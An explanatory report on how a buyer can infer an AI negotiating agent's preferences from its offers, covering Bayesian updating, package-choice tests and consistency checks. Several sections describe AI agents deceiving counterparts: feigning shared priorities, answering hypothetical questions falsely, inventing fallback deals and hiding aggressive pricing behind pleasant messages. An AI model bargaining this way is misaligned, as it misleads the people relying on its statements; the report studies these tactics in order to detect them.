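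An error in the assumed *discount factor*, which describes how much less the agent values a reward it has to wait for, can also distort the inferred reward function. So can an error in the model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Skalse and Abate prove that either error, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance.

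For the buyer, the first corresponds to the agent's patience and the second to how it expects the buyer to react. Suppose the agent keeps asking for $10,000. It may care a lot about price, or it may be in no hurry and expect the buyer to give in. A buyer who misjudges the agent's patience or expectations could also misjudge how much it cares about price. The theorems cover a single decision-maker in a fixed environment, so they don't transfer exactly to two parties who react to each other. They also describe the worst case, and the typical error may be much smaller.

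Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous rule, a tiny change in observed behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences. The theorem is less worrying here because, as they point out, their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between everything. The buyer has excluded such agents by fixing the scale of utility from 0 to 1.

The ambiguity matters most when the buyer wants to predict a response to something new. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with the branch of economics that estimates preferences from repeated choices, and find the same difficulty in both. Economists accept strong assumptions to resolve it because they want answers that past behavior can't supply directly. For example, one team estimated how Danes would respond to a lower tax on new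 cars, although that tax had hardly varied. Similarly, a buyer who proposes a new package has no earlier response to that package to rely on.

To learn the rule separately, the buyer can collect behavior on tasks where the rewards are known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends. If the buyer knows which language model the supplier uses, the buyer can give that model a scoring table, negotiate with it 10 or 20 times, and measure how quickly its target falls. This would probably rule out some concession rates. But the supplier's instructions may make its agent concede faster or more slowly than the buyer's copy, so the buyer should still consider a range of rates.

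### Offers shaped by what the agent thinks the buyer wants

An agent wants its offers accepted, so it has a reason to concede on whatever it believes the buyer cares about. Suppose it is about to concede one step on one issue. A step on issue i costs the agent wᵢ/2 and gains the buyer bᵢ/2, where bᵢ is the weight that the agent believes the buyer gives the issue. If the agent counts the buyer's gain at λ times its own, the softmax rule becomes

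P(concede on issue i) ∝ exp((β/2)(λbᵢ − wᵢ))

Only the difference λbᵢ − wᵢ affects the choice. A low weight for the agent and a high supposed weight for the buyer therefore have the same effect, and these two agents are impossible to tell apart by which issue they concede on:

| | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's weights (ignores the buyer, λ = 0) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
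| Second agent's weights (λ = 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second agent's belief about the buyer's weights | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance of conceding on the issue, either agent, β = 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The first agent concedes on warranty because it hardly cares about it. The second cares about all three issues equally but concedes on warranty because it thinks the buyer wants a long one. If the buyer began the talks by asking about warranty cover, the second explanation should have a high prior probability.

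When Cosentino and colleagues told language-model agents what the other side valued, the agents represented those preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, and their offers often responded to them. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on the preference weights the agents had been given. Both findings are reasons not to infer an agent's weights directly from its offers.

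Opening prices can be even more misleading. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied what each side knew about the other's limit in bargaining over cheap goods, with the same model playing both roles. An agent that knew only the range of the other side's possible limits tended to open near the end of that range most favorable to itself. Its opening price was beyond what the other side could accept in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both limits were known. A high opening price from a seller with only this partial knowledge therefore reflects what it thinks the buyer might pay more than its own minimum.

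The agent may also have a poor understanding of what the buyer wants. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that 30% of people's bargaining strategies involved active listening and probing for the other side's needs, while every language model it tested used them less than 5% of the time. An agent that doesn't ask has to guess what the buyer wants or rely on what the buyer happens to reveal.

The buyer knows what the agent has been told, so the cleanest evidence is the concessions the agent makes before the buyer reveals any priorities. Later, the buyer can show more interest in a different issue and see whether the agent's concessions shift to that issue. If they do, λ is well above zero, and the buyer should trust earlier estimates of the weights less.

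### Offers meant to mislead

An agent may also choose its offers to create a false impression of its preferences. In bargaining theory, an outcome is *separating* if different types of negotiator make different offers, so that an offer reveals the type, and *pooling* if they all make the same offer, so that it reveals nothing about type.

Suppose a supplier's minimum price is either $8,000 or $9,500, with equal probability. The buyer bids $9,600, and the supplier can accept or hold out for $10,000 at some risk of losing the sale. A supplier with the lower minimum gains $1,600 by accepting and $2,000 if holding out succeeds, so it should hold out only if the risk is below 20%. A supplier with the higher minimum gains $100 or $500, so it should hold out if the risk is below 80%.

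If the risk is 10%, both types hold out, so the buyer still can't tell which one it faces. If the risk is 30%, only the supplier with the higher minimum holds out, so a refusal reveals its type. In an intermediate case, where the supplier with the lower minimum bluffs half the time, a refusal raises the probability of the higher minimum from one half to two thirds. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a classic model by Grossman and Perry (1986) in which delay signals a party's type in a similar way. A buyer can learn more by making it riskier to hold out, for example by setting a credible deadline.

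An agent can easily fake a concession in an offer that the buyer is sure to refuse. The supplier's agent first offered a two-year warranty together with its full price of $10,000. If it expected a refusal, it could have made that offer even if limiting the warranty was its main concern. The same concession would be much stronger evidence of its preferences in a package that the buyer might well have accepted.

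*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) studied how a negotiator could lie about its priorities and still seem fair. In its example, two people divide three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5, while the woman values apples at $10 each and doesn't want oranges. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him the rest, which is worth $20 to each of them. If she pretends to like all fruit equally, three pieces each seems fair. She takes the apples, worth $30 to her, and he gets the oranges, worth $15 to him.

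In what Gratch and colleagues call the *fixed-pie lie*, a negotiator claims to have the same priorities as the other side. The lie works partly because many people already assume that a negotiation is a pure conflict over a fixed amount. It is optimal when the liar knows the other side's ranking and every issue can be divided into the same number of parts. The researchers checked all 14,400 combinations of two rankings over five issues and found that the lie never did worse than honesty.

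The result is less clear when the liar must first discover the other side's ranking. In simulations with opposite rankings, the liar could ask up to ten questions but had to reveal something about itself after each answer. The fixed-pie lie earned the most once the liar knew the whole ranking. After some intermediate numbers of questions, honesty did better, because an early lie could commit the liar to a position that later proved inconvenient.

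They also tested whether people would fall for it. Each of 75 online participants read a dialogue about dividing fruit and then considered an offer. The offer was the same for everyone, but the other negotiator's statements differed:

| What the other negotiator did | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the participant's own priorities | 88% | 3.73 |
| Stated its true priorities | 58% | 2.81 |
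| Asked questions but revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

The difference is large, though the participants only imagined the negotiation and couldn't make counter-offers. They trusted the liar about as much as the honest negotiator, so a buyer's trust is a poor guide to a negotiator's honesty.

Suppose the machine's buyer cares most about price, and the agent cares most about keeping the warranty short. The agent could pretend that price is its main concern too, hold it at $10,000 for several rounds, and then give up $1,000 as if this were a great sacrifice, asking for a one-year warranty in return. If the agent's estimated priorities closely match the buyer's own, the agent may be lying in this way, or the two sides may want the same things.

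The lie works best against a buyer who rewards apparent sacrifices. Another buyer might instead use the estimates to look for concessions the agent would readily make. That buyer would conclude that warranty matters little to the agent and ask for three years. The agent would then have to refuse or give up what it wanted most.

Language models also misled their counterparts in other recent tests. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing in bids had a deception rate above 0.84 even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't win more bids. *LLM Rationalis?* found that some models, most of all OpenAI's o4-mini, invented fallback deals. An invented fallback makes the agent's reservation value look higher than it is but has no direct bearing on the weights.

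In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the side that knew both limits made misleading claims but did worse. Uninformed buyers captured between 58% and 70% of the available gains, depending on the model, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%. The informed side opened slightly more softly than when both sides were informed, and conceded more. This is the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts, and it suggests that an ordinary language model's offers are less calculated than its messages.

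Training can change that. When the same researchers trained one version of the small model for profit, it sent nearly the same bland, pleasant messages as before but pushed its prices past the other side's limit. The buyer should therefore be more suspicious of the offers too when the agent has been trained for bargaining.

### Asking the agent to choose between packages

A buyer who only watches the agent's offers depends on the agent to make informative ones. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a game where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds according to a softmax rule. They prove that in some games, a leader who watches the follower's response to one fixed strategy can't be sure of learning enough to choose well, even from unlimited observations. A leader who varies its strategy to draw out informative responses can learn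 enough, and its expected shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many.

The buyer's version of this is to present two packages at once and ask which the agent prefers:

- $10,000, 60 days, one year
- $9,000, 90 days, one year

The first option lowers the agent's utility by half its delivery weight, and the second lowers it by half its price weight. The agent should choose the first if price matters more to it than delivery, and the second if delivery matters more. The buyer can interpret the choice without knowing the concession rate.

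The answer also helps to reveal the rate. On the evidence of the three offers, the probability that price outweighs delivery is 0.77 if the target falls by 0.1 per round and 0.35 if it falls by 0.2. The two assumptions therefore predict different answers. If the agent picks the package it likes less 5% of the time, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Before asking | Agent picks $10,000 and 60 days | Agent picks $9,000 and 90 days |
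|---|---|---|---|
| Price outweighs delivery | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Price is the heaviest issue | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Target falls by 0.1 per round | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

A second question can compare price with warranty in the same way. If the agent protects the price both times, the probability that price is heaviest rises to 0.98 under the slower rate and 0.88 under the faster one. These estimates started at 0.71 and 0.14, so two answers have nearly removed the disagreement. The buyer could also present three packages, each with one step conceded on a different issue, and ask the agent to rank them. If the ranking is truthful, it gives the whole order of importance at once.

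Negotiation teachers recommend something very similar to people, called *multiple equivalent simultaneous offers*, or MESOs. The offers are equivalent in that the negotiator making them values them equally. *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, suggests giving points to each option, building packages with about the same total, and usually presenting three. Medvec and Galinsky's *Putting More on the Table* also recommends MESOs as a way to understand the other side's interests. The negotiator reveals less this way than by stating priorities openly, and is content whichever package the other side picks.

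*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which offering a choice of equivalent packages led to better economic results and better relations between the parties than offering a single package. This supports using the method, but better deals with people are only indirect evidence that it would reveal an AI agent's preference weights.

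Making the packages equivalent for the buyer can change what the question measures. Suppose 30 days' faster delivery is worth only $600 to the buyer, so the second package should cost $9,400. If the agent's option values are linear in price, this discount lowers its utility by 0.3 times its price weight, while the faster delivery lowers it by 0.5 times its delivery weight. The agent should now refuse the discount only if its price weight is more than five thirds of its delivery weight. An agent with weights of 1/2 on price and 1/3 on delivery would choose the discount, so the buyer must not infer from that choice that delivery matters more to the agent.

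Using packages that the buyer values equally has another benefit. An agent that tries to please the buyer would normally lean towards the package it thinks the buyer prefers. If the buyer truthfully says that both are equally good, and the agent believes it, the agent has only its own preferences to go on.

### How a strategic agent can spoil the test

An agent that knows why the buyer is asking may choose its answer to influence the buyer's estimate. If the question is hypothetical, the agent loses nothing by answering falsely, and one that has been telling the fixed-pie lie can give an answer consistent with it. The buyer would then get a very precise estimate of preferences the agent doesn't have.

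The best defense against an agent that misrepresents its preferences is to promise to sign whichever package it picks. For example, an agent with weights of 1/3 on price, 1/2 on delivery and 1/6 on warranty values the package with 60-day delivery at 0.75 and the one at $9,000 at 0.83. If it picked the 60-day package to pretend that price matters more, it would lose 0.08 and have no later round in which to recover the loss. A binding choice ends the talks, so the buyer can't use the answer in this purchase, but the buyer still gets an acceptable package and has better evidence for the next order.

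The agent can still refuse both packages in the hope of a better pair, but a firm deadline makes this less likely.

When a binding choice isn't possible, the buyer can test a claim by proposing a swap that an honest negotiator would value equally, as Gratch and colleagues suggest. The man with the fruit could offer to take the apples and leave the oranges. Someone who liked all fruit equally wouldn't mind, but the woman would have to accept a bad deal or take back her claim.

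The supplier's third offer makes such a test easy. If price has half the weight, that offer of $10,000, 60 days and two years is worth 0.75 to the supplier's agent, the same as $9,000, 90 days and one year. The buyer can propose switching to the second package. An agent with weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 would gain 0.17 from the switch, so if the supplier's agent has claimed that price matters most but accepts at once, the buyer has good reason to doubt the claim. A shrewd agent might hesitate for a round to keep its claim believable, but it would risk losing a package it wants.

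## When the agent's offers do not follow one stable utility function

An agent built on a language model may not have fixed preferences, unlike the deceptive agents considered so far. It might stick to a price only because that number came up first, or act as if price mattered most in one round and delivery in the next. The buyer can't detect this from the spreadsheet alone, because the probabilities of the six orders always add up to 1, even when all six fit the offers badly.

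### Prices that follow the first number

Cosentino and colleagues, whose agents gained little from knowing the other side's priorities, also compared the agents' deals with their true weights. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, negotiated the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service and accessories. For each trial, the researchers drew random weights for both sides, within sensible limits (a seller always preferred a higher price). They ran 100 trials in each of four conditions. In the results, a utility of 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away and 1 is its best possible deal:

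| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Trials without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. In the 123 sedan deals, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to either side's price weight.

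Sellers also made concessions without getting anything in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got nearly the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Making the agents write down before every offer what they would give and what they would ask for in return did not make the deals more efficient.

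The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Sellers again conceded without compensation, and informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070, almost exactly as much as before. Qwen buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted, but DeepSeek buyers tended to grant it. Cosentino and colleagues report the comparison between final prices and price weights only for Qwen.

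That comparison concerns final deals, while the buyer of the machine is learning from single offers. A final price depends on both sides, so a seller's offers could reflect its weights even if the deal doesn't. But if the weights had strongly influenced the first price, they should also have predicted the final price better than they did. So many of the individual offers probably carried little information about the weights, though this hasn't been shown.

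The set-up probably explains some of this inconsistency. The agents' prompts labelled preferences "critical", "important" or "flexible" instead of giving numerical weights, so two sellers with quite different price weights could receive the same instructions. When an agent left a term such as the warranty out of its reply, the software could fill in the value from the other side's offer, making the agent appear to have conceded. A likelihood that assumes every option was chosen deliberately would wrongly treat that apparent concession as evidence of the agent's preferences.

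Habits like these weaken the evidence in an offer. Suppose an agent guided by its weights holds its first price for three rounds with probability 0.9 if price is the issue it weights most, and 0.3 if it is not. A buyer who sees the price held would raise the probability that price has the most weight from 0.33 to 0.60. Now suppose 70% of agents hold their first price whatever their weights are. The probabilities of holding become 0.97 and 0.79, and the same observation raises the buyer's estimate only to 0.38.

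### Opening offers from other models

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games by Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, on newer models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against itself, bargaining over one price. The seller's cost could be anywhere from 20 to 40, but its opening price was usually 50 or another multiple of five. A buyer who hears 50 therefore learns little about whether the cost is 25 or 35.

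The first price also predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. These correlations may be somewhat too high because Ríos and colleagues adjusted both prices by the same seller's cost and buyer's limit before comparing them, and that adjustment can create a correlation by itself.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test from Yale, in which five models from 2025 played every pairing over 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) gives the same numbers without naming the models and almost certainly describes the same study. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, and the other four models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. An opening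 price of $10,000 would suggest a cost of about $3,300 if the agent ran on o3 and $4,700 to $5,100 if it ran on one of the others. Those ratios also depend on the costs that the researchers assigned, so a buyer shouldn't apply them to a real supplier.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.2, the same payoff formulas in 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Because the payoffs were the same, the differences must come from how the models bargain. Anthropic likewise found in Project Swap that the model mattered more than the instructions.

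Stronger models avoid the crudest mistakes. Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the flagship models in none. In the Yale tournament, o3's share of the gains as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% from the cheapest products to the most expensive, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranged from 17% to 30%. An agent that never takes a loss and bargains consistently is easier to model, but its habits can still obscure its preferences. None of these three studies varied the weights on several issues, so nobody yet knows how much better the newest models' offers would reveal their preferences.

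### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Outside negotiation, researchers have tested whether a language model's choices fit any utility function. They usually ask it repeatedly to choose between pairs of outcomes and look for cycles in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had fewer cycles and that a utility function predicted their choices better.

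In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the preferences did not motivate the models. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons.

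This suggests that if a buyer asks the agent to choose between packages, its answers may form a perfectly consistent ranking that has little to do with how it makes offers. However, writing quality differs from a concession on price, and nobody has run the same test on negotiators.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives the strongest evidence against a single utility function. The study asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model with one ranking and independent random noise picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule far more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed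 the same.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied with both the model and the subject. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to describe its choices about the runaway car, but its choices about the jokes required about three.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a single ranking can predict most choices and still miss a regular pattern in the rest. A model's preferences can also change with the scenario. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Some models' preferences shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, while others' hardly changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning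 For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that results of such consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. So a good result for one model on one subject doesn't show that a supplier's agent will be consistent about warranties.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models largely chose among investment portfolios as utility theory requires, and that they respected dominance. But their relative preference between two portfolios changed when other options were present, which violates Luce's condition and is therefore inconsistent with the softmax rule.

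### Updating when every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so it can assign nearly all the probability to one that describes the agent poorly. Each offer adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log odds between two hypotheses. If one hypothesis predicts the offers even slightly better on average, this sum keeps growing and the odds approach certainty.

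Suppose an agent weights price most, then delivery, then warranty in half of its offers and reverses that order in the other half, always choosing by softmax with β = 6. Price and warranty are each the heaviest issue in half of the offers and the lightest in the rest, so their option values both average 0.77. Delivery is always in the middle and averages 0.79. After several thousand offers, the buyer would be almost certain, wrongly, that delivery is the heaviest issue.

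In a short record, some of the six orders can fit better than others by chance. If the agent picked all its packages at random, the orders would fit equally well on average, but after ten offers the odds between "price, delivery, warranty" and its reverse would typically differ from even by a factor of about 38 in one direction or the other.

Now suppose that the machine supplier's agent, after its three regular offers, proposes $8,000, 90 days and a three-year warranty. The option values are (0, 1, 0), so the package's utility to the agent is simply its delivery weight. Under softmax with β = 6, the update is:

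| Order of importance | After three offers | Probability of the fourth offer | After four offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, warranty | 0.358 | 0.005 | 0.271 |
| Price, warranty, delivery | 0.217 | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| Delivery, price, warranty | 0.217 | 0.013 | 0.446 |
| Delivery, warranty, price | 0.080 | 0.013 | 0.164 |
| Warranty, price, delivery | 0.080 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Warranty, delivery, price | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.037 |

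The probability that price is the heaviest issue falls from 0.57 to 0.33, while the probability for delivery rises from 0.30 to 0.61. The entropy of the posterior falls from 2.28 bits to 2.00, so the buyer has become more confident. Yet every row gave the offer a low probability. An agent that picked one of the 27 packages at random would make this offer with a probability of 0.037, nearly three times the highest probability in any row.

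The buyer can also compare the whole softmax model with random choice. For each offer, the buyer divides the model's predicted probability, averaged over the six rows as before, by 1/27, the probability under random choice. The product of these ratios measures the evidence for softmax over random choice. It was 23 to 1 after three offers and falls to about 4 to 1 after the fourth.

Even 4 to 1 overstates how well softmax fits the offers. The opening offer alone contributes a factor of 7, because softmax makes the agent's favorite package likely and random choice doesn't, but almost any seller would open with its favorite package. On the three later offers together, softmax does worse than random choice, at 0.56 to 1.

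Before deciding that the agent is erratic, the buyer should check the other likelihoods. Here are the results for softmax and for a target utility with σ = 0.1 and two concession rates:

| Model | Evidence over random choice, three offers | Evidence over random choice, four offers | Price heaviest | Delivery heaviest | Warranty heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 6 | 23 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
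| Target falls by 0.1 per round | 133 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Target falls by 0.2 per round | 96 | 151 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The danger is clearest with the slower target model, which gave the fourth offer a probability of only 0.004, about a ninth of its probability under random choice, and then assigned a 98% probability to delivery being the heaviest issue. The faster model predicted the offer better than random choice did. The weights that fitted the first three offers exactly at the faster rate (0.2 on price and 0.4 on each of the other issues) also make the fourth offer worth 0.4, exactly the target. So an agent with stable preferences could have made the fourth offer, even though it looks erratic to a buyer who expects slow concessions. If the fifth offer went back to $10,000, 60 days and two years, that explanation would fail too, because the package would be worth 0.6 to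 this agent when its target was 0.2.

### Signs that no stable preferences fit

A surprising offer is the first sign, but the buyer needs to know how surprising it is. Under softmax, nine of the 27 packages were no more probable than the fourth offer, and their combined probability was 0.033. If the model were correct, an offer at least this improbable would still appear in about one of every eight negotiations with four offers. The buyer therefore has reason to look further after one such offer, and to distrust the model after two in a short negotiation.

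Reversals are easier to spot. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes small models such as GPT-4o-mini that, as buyers, offered a price and then made lower offers. People seldom do this, because it makes their earlier offers less believable. When a negotiation covers several issues, a reversal is clear if the new offer is better for the agent on at least one issue and worse on none. The fourth offer is not a clear reversal, because the agent went back from 60 days to 90 but also gave up $2,000 and a year of warranty. Even a clear reversal may have an ordinary cause, such as another customer taking the earlier delivery slot.

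A dominated offer, one that is worse for the agent than a package it has just refused, is stronger evidence. If the agent had turned down $9,000, 90 days and two years just before its fourth offer, no set of positive weights could explain both decisions. An offer that is merely worse for the agent than its own earlier offers is a concession, so it doesn't count.

The buyer can also check the agent's choices for cycles. A cycle is informative with any number of packages, but finding none means little with only three, because an agent that chose at random in all three pairs would avoid a cycle 75% of the time. That falls to 37.5% with four packages (six pairs) and 12% with five (ten pairs).

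Economists have a more general test for choices under a budget, the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). If an agent picks one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much. An agent violates GARP if a chain of such preferences ranks one bundle at least as high as another, but the agent chose the second when the first cost less. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, explained in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), shows that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function can explain them. A computer can check even a long record quickly, since the work grows with the cube of the number of choices (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025).

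To use the test, the buyer could give the agent four points to use on better terms. At first, an extra $500 takes two points and an extra ten days for delivery takes one. The agent uses all four points on price and gets $1,000. The buyer then swaps the two rates, and the agent uses all four points on delivery and gets 20 days. Each time, the other bundle would have taken only two points. These choices imply that the agent prefers $1,000 to 20 days and also 20 days to $1,000, so no single utility function that values both money and delivery time can explain them.

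*Revealed Rationality* also describes the *critical cost efficiency index*, which measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest share of the budget at which the contradiction disappears. The index is 0.5 here and would be 1 for a fully consistent agent. The test requires the agent to answer hypothetical questions, which a supplier's agent may decline to do.

If the record is long enough, the buyer can estimate the weights separately from early and late offers. A large difference suggests that the agent's preferences or its way of bargaining have changed. Four offers are too few for this. The fourth offer has a probability of 0.0066 if the agent drew completely new weights before making it and 0.0064 if the weights stayed the same, so the buyer can't tell from it whether they changed. This is true even though the fourth offer, taken alone, gives delivery a probability of 0.67 and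 price 0.17, which looks like a sharp break from the first three.

The best evidence comes from repeating the same situation. A buyer who can open several sessions with the supplier's agent, or who knows its model and can run a copy, can stop each session at the same point and compare the next offers. A copy without the supplier's instructions can show how noisy the model is, but not what the supplier wants. The test that Chawla and colleagues used also works here. If the agent picks A over B and B over C in 14 of 20 sessions each, it should pick A over C in about 14 or more. If it picks A over C in only eight, the gap is twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The buyer should vary the wording and the order of the packages, because an agent that always picks the first package listed can look very consistent.

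### Making the estimate less sensitive

The simplest protection is to add a seventh row to the table for an agent that chooses at random. If this row starts with a probability of 0.1, it falls to 0.03 after the four offers, so it barely changes the result. Its probability falls because the row only covers an agent that makes every offer at random, and the first three offers look too regular for that.

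It is better to let any single offer be random. Chawla and colleagues do this for choices between two items, and the same idea works for 27 packages:

P(x | H) = α/27 + (1 − α) × softmax probability of x

With α = 0.2, no offer can have a probability below 0.007 under any hypothesis, which limits how far one strange offer can shift the odds. The fourth offer then has a 59% chance of being one of the random ones. Price and delivery end up level:

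| Method | Price heaviest | Delivery heaviest | Warranty heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 6, no change | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Each offer random with probability 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| β equally likely to be 3, 6 or 12 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Likelihoods raised to the power 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Each offer's influence halves every round | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 10% chance of new preferences each round | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

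Allowing for random offers makes the buyer learn more slowly from a consistent agent. After the first three offers, the probability that price has the largest weight would have been 0.54 instead of 0.57. The buyer also has to guess α, but can put several values on the list.

The buyer can use the offers to estimate β, and so how reliable the agent is. The first three offers were 18 times as likely under β = 12 as under random choice, and 9 times as likely under β = 3. Including the fourth offer cut these ratios to 0.2 and 4.5, so the buyer would now think the agent much less reliable. However, this means one strange offer makes the buyer discount all the others, including those the agent may have chosen carefully.

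*Tempered updating* raises every offer's likelihood to a power below 1, like the earlier discount for messages that overlap with offers. For these six rows, a power of 0.5 has exactly the same effect as halving β to 3. Tempering is easy to apply, but the four offers don't show which power is right, and it weakens good evidence as much as bad.

Forgetting old offers helps if the agent has changed, for example because the supplier has updated its instructions, but it does harm when the latest offer is a fluke. If each offer's influence halves every round, the fourth offer counts twice as much as the third, and the probability for delivery rises to 0.64. The buyer also loses the benefit of a long record, because the combined weight of all the offers never exceeds that of two offers at full weight.

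A model of changing preferences is more principled. Before each new offer, the buyer moves every probability slightly towards 1/6:

new prior = 0.9 × posterior + 0.1 × 1/6

This corresponds to a 10% chance per round that the agent draws a new order of priorities at random. It makes almost no difference here, because even an agent that has switched to putting delivery first would rarely make the fourth offer. The method works well only once the agent has made several consistent offers after the change, and it prevents the buyer from ever becoming fully certain.

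Chawla and colleagues recommend fitting a mixture of several rankings, but this requires far more data than a buyer can get from a handful of offers. Their 50 items make 1,225 pairs, and they presented each pair in four wordings and two orders, for at least 9,800 comparisons per model and subject. In tests with simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

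If only one offer looks strange, allowing for random offers makes the most sense. If the agent's offers seem noisy throughout, the buyer should estimate β. If several offers in a row point to new priorities, a model of changing preferences fits better. The probability for delivery ranges from 0.44 to 0.64 across all the methods, so reporting 0.61 alone would be misleading.

### Declining to report weights

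Sometimes the offers don't support any estimate of the weights. The buyer should decide in advance what would lead to that conclusion. One reasonable rule is to report weights only if the model predicted the offers after the opening one better than random choice would. With four offers, softmax fails this test at 0.56 to 1, and the slower target model barely passes at 1.2 to 1. The faster target model passes easily at 13 to 1, so the buyer could report its estimates with a warning that they depend on a fast concession rate. A dominated offer or a repeated cycle should count against all three models.

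Withholding the weights leaves the buyer unable to calculate which trades the agent would mind least, but the buyer can still propose two or three packages and see which one the agent accepts. The fourth offer, which is still open, has the lowest price and the longest warranty, and its only drawback for the buyer is the 90-day wait. A buyer who can accept the wait should probably take this offer, whatever the agent's weights are.
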